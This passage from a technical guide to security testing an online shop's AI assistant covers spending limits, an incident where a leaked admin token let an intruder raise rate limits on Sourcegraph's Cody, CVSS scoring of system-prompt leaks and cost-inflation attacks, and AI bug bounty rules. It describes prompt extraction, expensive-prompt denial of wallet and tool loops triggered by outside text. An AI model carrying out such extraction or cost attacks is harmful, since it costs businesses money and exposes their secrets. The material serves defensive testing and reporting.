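Deleting saved slightly more money than compressing but ruined most of the tasks that needed the records, so it is a poor choice for anything beyond single questions. Compression depends on the software identifying which facts matter. This is easy at the shop because an order has a number, a status and a delivery date, and the software can drop the courier's free text.

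The saving grows with the length of the session. If the shop's assistant kept its latest tool return in full and cut each earlier one from 1,000 tokens to 50, it would read 109,300 tokens in the previous section's 30-call session instead of 495,000. The input would cost $0.33 instead of $1.49, though the provider's discount for repeated text would narrow that gap.

### Missing limits and a case of changed ones

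Few tool servers have limits of their own. Zhang, Xia and colleagues searched the code in 3,830 public repositories of tool servers and related software that use the Model Context Protocol, and found signs of at least one of the four kinds of limit in 71 (1.9%). None had all four, and 67 of the 71 had only one. A manual check of 40 clear cases matched the search results every time.

The share of agents that run without limits may be lower than 98%, because limits can be set outside the tool. The researchers argue that the application calling the tool should enforce them, and an owner can also set them in a gateway or with the provider, where a search of tool code would not find them. But based on the scan, an owner who installs a public tool server should not expect it to have its own limits.

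An attacker who gains administrator access can raise limits that otherwise work. Sourcegraph, a company that makes tools for searching code, offered its AI coding assistant, Cody, for free with a rate limit on each account. *Security update* (Sev, 2023) reports that an engineer accidentally published an administrator's access token in a code change on July 14, 2023. On August 30, somebody used the token to become an administrator. The intruder, or someone connected to them, built an app that gave people direct access to the language model behind Cody. Users created free accounts and asked the intruder to raise their limits. The app and its instructions drew close to 2 million views.

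Sourcegraph noticed the rise in use and removed the intruder's access about six and a half hours after the takeover. It also temporarily reduced the limits for all free users, including honest ones. The limits had not failed technically, but administrators could raise them. Sev's account gives no sign of a second, fixed limit that administrators could not raise, which would have been useful. OWASP lists the incident among the references for its 2025 entry on unbounded consumption.

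### A sequence for testing limits

The tester should run these steps on the shop's staging copy, under the test plan's $50 ceiling. The examples below use a low cap of $0.05 per conversation to keep the test cheap.

1. List every limit, with what it counts, whom it covers, when it acts and who can change it. Then check in the provider's records that each setting arrived.
2. Trip each limit with ordinary use. The $0.05 cap should end a conversation after about five normal questions.
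3. Keep the number of requests the same and make each one larger, first with long messages and then with questions that need a lot of reasoning. A limit on tokens or money should act sooner than before.
4. Start again in a new conversation, a new browser session and a new account, and note which counters return to zero. A total that covers all visitors should keep rising.
5. Spend about $0.04 of the cap, then send ten questions at once. If the software does not reserve money, all ten may go through and take the total to nearly $0.15.
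6. Make the order lookup fail, and count how many retries follow and whether they count towards the cap. Also close the page during several long replies. Then compare the shop's counters with the provider's usage records.
7. Try to change a limit from an ordinary account. Then have an administrator change one, and see whether anybody receives an alert.
8. Trip each limit again and, while it is in force, send the 200 genuine past questions from other accounts.

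The last step uses the shop's own criterion, which allows the assistant to wrongly refuse no more than 2 of the 200. A cap on each visitor should pass easily, but a daily total will probably fail because it runs out for everyone at once. To limit the harm, the shop can reserve part of the total, such as $40 of $100, for customers who have signed in and have an order, so that an anonymous attacker can use up only the other $60. OWASP also recommends that a system under heavy load keep part of its service running. The shop could still offer order lookup through an ordinary web form that needs no model.

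The tester should repeat the last step with the courier as the attacker, so that a long tracking update uses up an honest customer's budget. The tester should record what that customer saw, whether they got the delivery date, and how long they waited before the assistant would answer again.

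## Ranking and reporting findings

After a test, an organization has to decide which findings to fix first. Security teams usually start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS suits flaws that expose data or stop a service, but it doesn't account for the usage charges an attack can run up.

### How CVSS computes a score

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS. In version 3.1, published in 2019, the scorer chooses a value for each of eight base metrics, and most values correspond to numbers. Four metrics describe how hard the attack is. Three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity (protection of data from unauthorized changes) and availability. The last, scope, records whether the damage reaches beyond the vulnerable component.

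Open WebUI's prompt exposure, in which the server sent hidden prompts to ordinary users' browsers, already has a published score. These are the values in OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), with the numbers that CVSS assigns to them:

| Metric | Value | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network (the attacker can be anywhere) | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 |
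| Privileges required | Low (an ordinary account) | 0.62 |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged | – |
| Confidentiality loss (*C*) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity loss (*I*) | None | 0 |
| Availability loss (*A*) | None | 0 |

The scorer multiplies the four access numbers together and computes the impact separately:

- exploitability: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
- impact: 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595

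The base score is their sum, 6.430, rounded up to the next tenth, which gives 6.5. Scores from 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. When the scope changes, the impact formula differs slightly and the scorer multiplies the sum by 1.08. If the impact is zero, the score is 0.0 however easy the attack is.

### Whether a leaked prompt deserves 6.5

All of the impact in this score comes from rating confidentiality loss as high. Under CVSS 3.1, "high" means that the attacker obtains everything in the component, or something whose disclosure does direct and serious harm. "Low" means that the attacker obtains some restricted information, but its disclosure does no serious harm. If the prompts only tell a model to be polite and keep its answers short, "low" fits better and the score falls to 4.3. If the administrator would be happy to publish them, "none" fits and the score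 is 0.0.

The scorer still had a reason to choose "high". Under the CVSS rules, a base score reflects the reasonable worst case across every installation of a product, and some administrators will have put passwords or private business rules in their prompts. So 6.5 is defensible for Open WebUI as a product, but too high for many of the people who run it. An owner can adjust for this with CVSS's optional environmental metrics. Setting the confidentiality requirement to low halves the confidentiality value of 0.56 and lowers the score to 4.7.

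The advisory in OSV lists a second impact, manipulation of the model's input and output, but its score leaves this out. Counting it as a low loss of integrity would have raised the score to 7.1. Leaving it out seems right because reading a prompt changes nothing. An attacker who then manipulates the model has carried out another attack, which needs its own evidence and score.

### Scoring a runaway bill

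Suppose a customer with an ordinary account can run up the shop's model charges. The access conditions are the same as for Open WebUI, and nobody reads or changes any data, so availability is the only impact left to score.

| Availability loss | When it would fit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant keeps working and the shop pays | 0.0 |
| Low | Replies slow down or sometimes fail | 4.3 |
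| High | The assistant stops for everyone | 6.5 |

On a strict reading, denial of wallet scores 0.0, because the service stays up and no base metric measures money. Choosing "low" for availability to avoid reporting 0.0 beside a large bill is hard to defend unless replies slowed down.

The score can rise after a repair that reduces the shop's losses. With no spending limit, an attacker who sends the $0.486 message from the section on expensive calls once a minute costs the shop about $700 a day, and the finding scores 0.0. If the shop caps its total spending at $100 a day, the same attacker uses up the money in about three and a half hours, and the assistant is off until the next morning. The cap cuts the shop's maximum loss by six-sevenths but raises the score to 6.5. Both scores are correct under the rules. The tester should report the score and the cost together, along with the full list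 of metric values so that readers can see which choice produced the score.

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table but did not add a metric for money.

### Rating a finding by what it leads to

OWASP's 2026 entry on hidden context lets severity range from informational to critical. According to Invicti, the critical rating is for disclosure that can chain to remote code execution (running the attacker's own commands on a system) or large-scale data theft. This range handles leaks of harmless prompts much better than CVSS does. However, it also makes severity easier to inflate, because a tester can link almost any leak to a serious outcome by imagining enough steps in between. A tester who claims such a chain should therefore demonstrate each step or say which ones are guesses.

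Microsoft rates flaws in its online services mainly by the data they expose. It sorts data into four classes, from highly confidential to public, and its examples of the top class include payment data, customer data and software tokens. A missing access check is critical if it reveals another customer's sensitive data, and moderate if it lets an unprivileged user see non-sensitive data. Under this method, a working credential in the shop's prompt would rank at the top and a list of style rules near the bottom, and nobody would have to predict what an attacker would do next.

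For resource consumption, the software company Red Hat rates flaws that cause conditions like denial of service on a model as moderate. It reserves its two higher ratings for flaws that let an attacker read, modify or delete other users' data, or act with their privileges. With a fixed rating, testers don't have to argue over "none", "low" and "high", but a $5 loss and a $50,000 loss are rated the same.

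OWASP has also started a scoring method for AI, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, and Spektion, a security vendor, still gave that as the version in mid-2026. The method combines four things:

- a CVSS 4.0 base score
- an agentic risk score, for what the agent can do and reach
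- a threat multiplier
- a mitigation factor

The risk score depends on factors such as how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to the unofficial summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. The shop's assistant, which can only look up orders, should score lower than an agent that can issue refunds or send emails, even when both have the same flaw.

AIVSS does not resolve the difficulty of scoring denial of wallet, because it starts from a CVSS base score. Two testers who disagree over whether a bill is a loss of availability will also disagree on the AIVSS score. Version 0.8 is early and its weights may change, so anyone who uses it should record the version.

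### What bug bounty programmes accept

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its products. The rules show which findings the company thinks are worth paying for. In their rules, the large AI companies mostly take the position that system prompts are not secret.

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems does not count extracting a service's system prompt, "by interacting with the service or otherwise", as a vulnerability. It does count extracting another user's input, which it rates as important if the data is confidential. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which pays between $250 and $30,000, lists both system prompt leakage attempts and denial of service among the submissions that typically earn nothing.

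When Google (2023) first extended its rewards to generative AI, it accepted prompt extraction only if the extracted text contained sensitive information. Google has since moved AI flaws into a separate programme. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, that programme pays for attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, and for *persistent* denial of service. It excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks (persuading a model to break its safety rules) and alignment issues, which Google wants people to report through its products.

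OpenAI runs two bounty programmes. Its security bounty excludes issues that concern only the content of prompts and responses, unless they have a directly verifiable security impact on a covered service. It also excludes answers in which the model only pretends to reveal secrets, and it forbids testers to disrupt OpenAI's systems. OpenAI (2026) added a safety bounty in March that accepts flaws exposing the company's proprietary information, but it does not specify whether a system prompt qualifies. The safety bounty also covers ways to evade account bans and controls on automated use, which is how a person with many free accounts would run up a provider's costs.

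| Company | Leaked system prompt | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Typically no award | Typically no award |
| Google | In 2023, accepted only with sensitive information in it | Accepted if persistent |
| OpenAI | Needs a verifiable security impact; the safety bounty accepts leaks of proprietary information | Rules forbid disrupting systems |

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. In 2023, four vendors added exclusions for issues such as prompt extraction and off-topic replies. Only two policies mentioned resource consumption; one accepted reports of it and the other excluded them.

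The reasons vendors gave for excluding various AI issues fit leaked prompts fairly well. They cited a lack of demonstrable impact in eight cases, expected model behaviour in seven, and reports that nobody could reproduce reliably in five. A bounty for prompts would also attract many invented ones, and the company would have to pay someone to check each against the real text.

A system prompt sometimes holds a key or a private address, and a flat exclusion of prompt leakage gives outsiders little reason to report such a leak. Google's 2023 condition and OpenAI's demand for a verifiable impact preserve that incentive. Piao and colleagues found that nine of the ten policies mentioning model extraction accepted reports of it, probably because the model is the vendor's intellectual property. For a small company that rents its model, the prompt may be the nearest equivalent, so the exclusions of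 a company with its own model are a poor template.

The reasons to exclude denial of service are mostly practical. Testing for it can hurt real customers, and the company learns nothing new from a large flood of requests, because a large enough flood will slow down any service. The word "persistent" in Google's rule identifies the interesting cases, because an outage that outlasts the attack suggests a fault in the software. Microsoft likewise says it may handle some denial-of-service flaws in its online services case by case if the attacker needs few resources to exploit them. A single short message that triggers 32,000 tokens of output would seem to qualify.

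None of these Microsoft, Google and OpenAI programmes offers a reward for findings that inflate a customer's bill. They cover the companies' own products, and a customer who rents a model pays much of the cost of a runaway call. If the shop copied Microsoft's list of exclusions into its own test plan, it would leave out the finding that could cost it $700 a day.

### How OWASP ranks categories

A category's position on OWASP's 2026 list depends mostly on a vote among practitioners, though clients sometimes read it as a ready-made priority. Invicti explains that OWASP gave the vote three quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents one quarter. Of these incidents, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to classify. Cyber Security News reports that the incidents came from public vulnerability databases and collections of AI harms.

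The vote and the incidents disagreed most over two categories. Practitioners put prompt injection first, while the incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. Practitioners put misinformation near the bottom, and the incidents put it near the top. Here is how the weighting works with invented scores out of 10:

| Category | Vote | Incidents | Three quarters to one quarter | Equal weights |
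|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much feared, seldom recorded | 10 | 1 | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| Little feared, often recorded | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

With equal weights, the order would reverse. OWASP defends its weighting by citing a "defence effect", in which few clean cases of prompt injection reach a public database because teams work hard to stop it. That is plausible, but the low count could mean that practitioners overrate the problem, and incident counts alone are not enough to tell which. Bills are probably undercounted too, because people tend to report them to individual projects or their provider, not to a vulnerability database.

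Even a perfect ranking of categories would not rank the shop's findings, because a category's place reflects the whole industry and the shop needs to know what a particular flaw allows in its own system. Unbounded Consumption is sixth on the 2026 list and Hidden Context Exposure is eighth, so ranking by category would put a loop that wastes twenty cents ahead of a leaked database password. The choice of category is also partly a matter of judgment. Invicti notes that a credential embedded in hidden context is also a case of Sensitive Information Disclosure, which is second, so relabelling the finding would move it up six places even though the leak is the same.

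The category is still useful in a report because the developer can use it to find the relevant guidance. The owner can also use it to count similar findings from year to year, as long as the report gives the edition.

### Ranking four findings from the shop

Suppose the test produced four findings, ranked below by what an attacker gains, how easily, and what stops them. The CVSS scores are based on an attacker who is an anonymous visitor for the two leaks and has an ordinary account for the other two findings.

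| Order | Finding | CVSS 3.1 | What the attacker gains | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt contains a working database password | 9.8 | Every order record, and the ability to change them | The same day |
| 2 | A $0.486 message, sent once a minute | 0.0, 4.3 or 6.5 | About $700 a day of the shop's money, per account | Temporary quota the same day, proper fix within the week |
| 3 | A tool loop, which a cap stops after ten calls | 0.0 or 4.3 | About $0.20 per conversation | The next planned change |
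| 4 | The prompt leaks, but contains only style rules | 0.0 or 5.3 | A copy of the assistant's manner | Record it |

**The password** comes first because an attacker can use it without going through the model. Its score of 9.8 is based on a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which fits a password that gives full control of a database reachable from the internet. The owner can check whether the database accepts connections only from the shop's own server. If it does, an outsider would need another way in first, and the finding is less urgent.

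A low success rate is a weak reason to lower the score, because an attacker can keep asking, at no cost, until the password appears. If it appeared in 3 of 150 attempts, a scorer could still argue that the attack depends partly on luck and raise the complexity to high, which lowers the score to 8.1.

OpenAI's safety bounty requires a success rate of at least 50% in one category, where text planted by an outsider hijacks another person's agent. That threshold makes more sense there because the attacker may get only one chance with each victim. Applying it to system prompt extraction would be a mistake because the attacker can keep retrying.

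**The expensive message** ranks second, although its CVSS score could be anywhere from 0.0 to 6.5. At $0.486 a minute, one account would cost $699.84 a day, compared with $15.12 for ordinary questions at the same pace. An attack that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and went unnoticed until 9 a.m. on Monday would cost about $1,840 with one account and about $18,400 with ten. The attacker needs no special skill once they have the wording.

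A temporary daily quota per account limits the loss while the developers work on a better fix. A quota of $5 a day stops the attacker after 11 messages at the present price and still allows an honest customer more than 470 normal questions. A cap of 4,000 output tokens would not be enough by itself, because it lowers the price of the attacker's message only to $0.066, or $95 a day at one message a minute.

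**The tool loop** is the same kind of flaw as the expensive message, but a working limit keeps it to about $0.20 a conversation, so an attacker would need some 500 conversations to cost the shop $100. Ranking it third therefore depends on a second limit that applies across an account's conversations, and the report should say whether the tester checked it. The ranking also depends on who can trigger the loop. If the courier's tracking text can, honest customers will hit the cap and not get their delivery dates, and the finding should rank above one that would only cost the shop an amount it could easily afford.

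**The leaked style rules** rank last, and the report can call the finding informational. It could get a higher CVSS score than the expensive message, 5.3 against 4.3, if the tester scored both losses as low. The leak would deserve a higher rank if a later attack worked clearly better with the leaked text than with an invented prompt for a similar shop. A company that sells its prompt as a product might also reasonably rank the leak higher, but because of the commercial loss.

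### What a useful report contains

Testers now have a harder time convincing companies that their findings are real. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty on October 1, 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a surge of automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Companies trust a hired tester more than a stranger at first, but a leaked prompt is one of the easiest findings to report falsely by accident, and a scanner can produce dozens of these false findings in an afternoon.

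Good evidence can also earn a larger bounty. In the Copilot programme, Microsoft offers $6,000 for a high-quality report of an important information disclosure and $2,000 for a low-quality report of the same flaw. It asks for the conversation's identifier, presumably so its staff can look up the exchange, and the flaw must work on the latest version. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers the flaws OpenAI reports in other people's software. These reports typically include a summary of the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw. If an automated system found the flaw, a security engineer reviews the disclosure before it goes out.

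For the shop's second finding, an entry might look like this. The results are invented but consistent with the earlier figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | An ordinary account can cost the shop about $700 a day |
| Category | LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption |
| Tested on | Staging copy, with the date, the exact model version and its settings |
| Access needed | One free account, chat window only |
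| Method | One question a minute that calls for long reasoning, each in a new conversation; wording in a restricted appendix |
| Result | 11 messages used 22,000 input and 352,000 output tokens, reasoning included, and cost $5.35 |
| Baseline | An ordinary question on the same subject, with the same model and settings: 2,000 input and 300 output tokens, $0.0105 |
| Factor | 46 times the baseline in cost, 107 times in output tokens |
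| Prices used | $3 per million input tokens, $15 per million output, no discount for stored text |
| Why the test stopped | It passed the agreed limit of $5 per account per day |
| Extrapolated | $700 a day; the shop confirmed that no later limit would apply |
| Limits that failed | No account quota exists; the limit on requests allowed one a minute |
| CVSS 3.1 | 0.0, with no loss of availability seen |
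| Proposed fix | A $5 daily quota that reserves each call's maximum price before sending it |
| Retest | The same method with new wording, then the 200 genuine past questions |

The result row separates what the tester measured from what the tester calculated. The tester measured a cost of $5.35 for eleven messages and projected a loss of $700 a day, which readers should be able to challenge. The report should also state how many replies ran at once. At 320 seconds a reply, up to six would overlap, and a limit of one at a time would cut the daily loss to about $131.

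Token counts belong beside the dollar figures because prices change quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the shop's costs fell that fast, the same attack would cost $54 a day a year later. Somebody comparing the two reports in dollars would conclude that the shop had fixed most of the problem, even though the attack would still use 46 million output tokens a day. The price can also rise when the shop moves to a better model. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5, those tokens would cost about $2,300 a day.

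Token counts are not directly comparable across models, because models split text into tokens differently and a new model may reason for longer or stop sooner. The shop can use the counts to reprice an old result on the same model, but after a change of model the tester has to run the attack again.

An entry for a leak should give the number of successful attempts out of the total, such as "3 of 150", which is much more informative than "reproducible". It should mark each recovered line as confirmed, probable or unsupported, and identify the part of the hidden context it came from. If the tester tried a follow-on attack, the entry should give its success rate with and without the leaked text. If testing found no leak, the report should still include an entry, with the upper limit on the leak rate that the number of attempts supports.

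The report is itself sensitive because it contains both the hidden prompt and the messages that extract it. The tester should mask all but the last few characters of each credential, which are enough for the owner to identify it, and put the full attack wording in an appendix that fewer people can access. The tester should also leave out any requests saved for the retest, since the developer may block those specific requests. If an AI system found the flaw or drafted the entry, the tester should disclose that and name the person who checked it. Piao and colleagues found that a few vendors already address the use of AI in reports, for example by requiring disclosure.

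Some findings will stay unfixed, and the one about the style rules probably should. The report can record who accepted the risk, on what date, and which changes would call for a new decision. For the style rules, those changes could include a new tool or a password added to the prompt. For the tool loop, they could include a higher cap, a more expensive model, or a supplier being allowed to write longer tracking updates.
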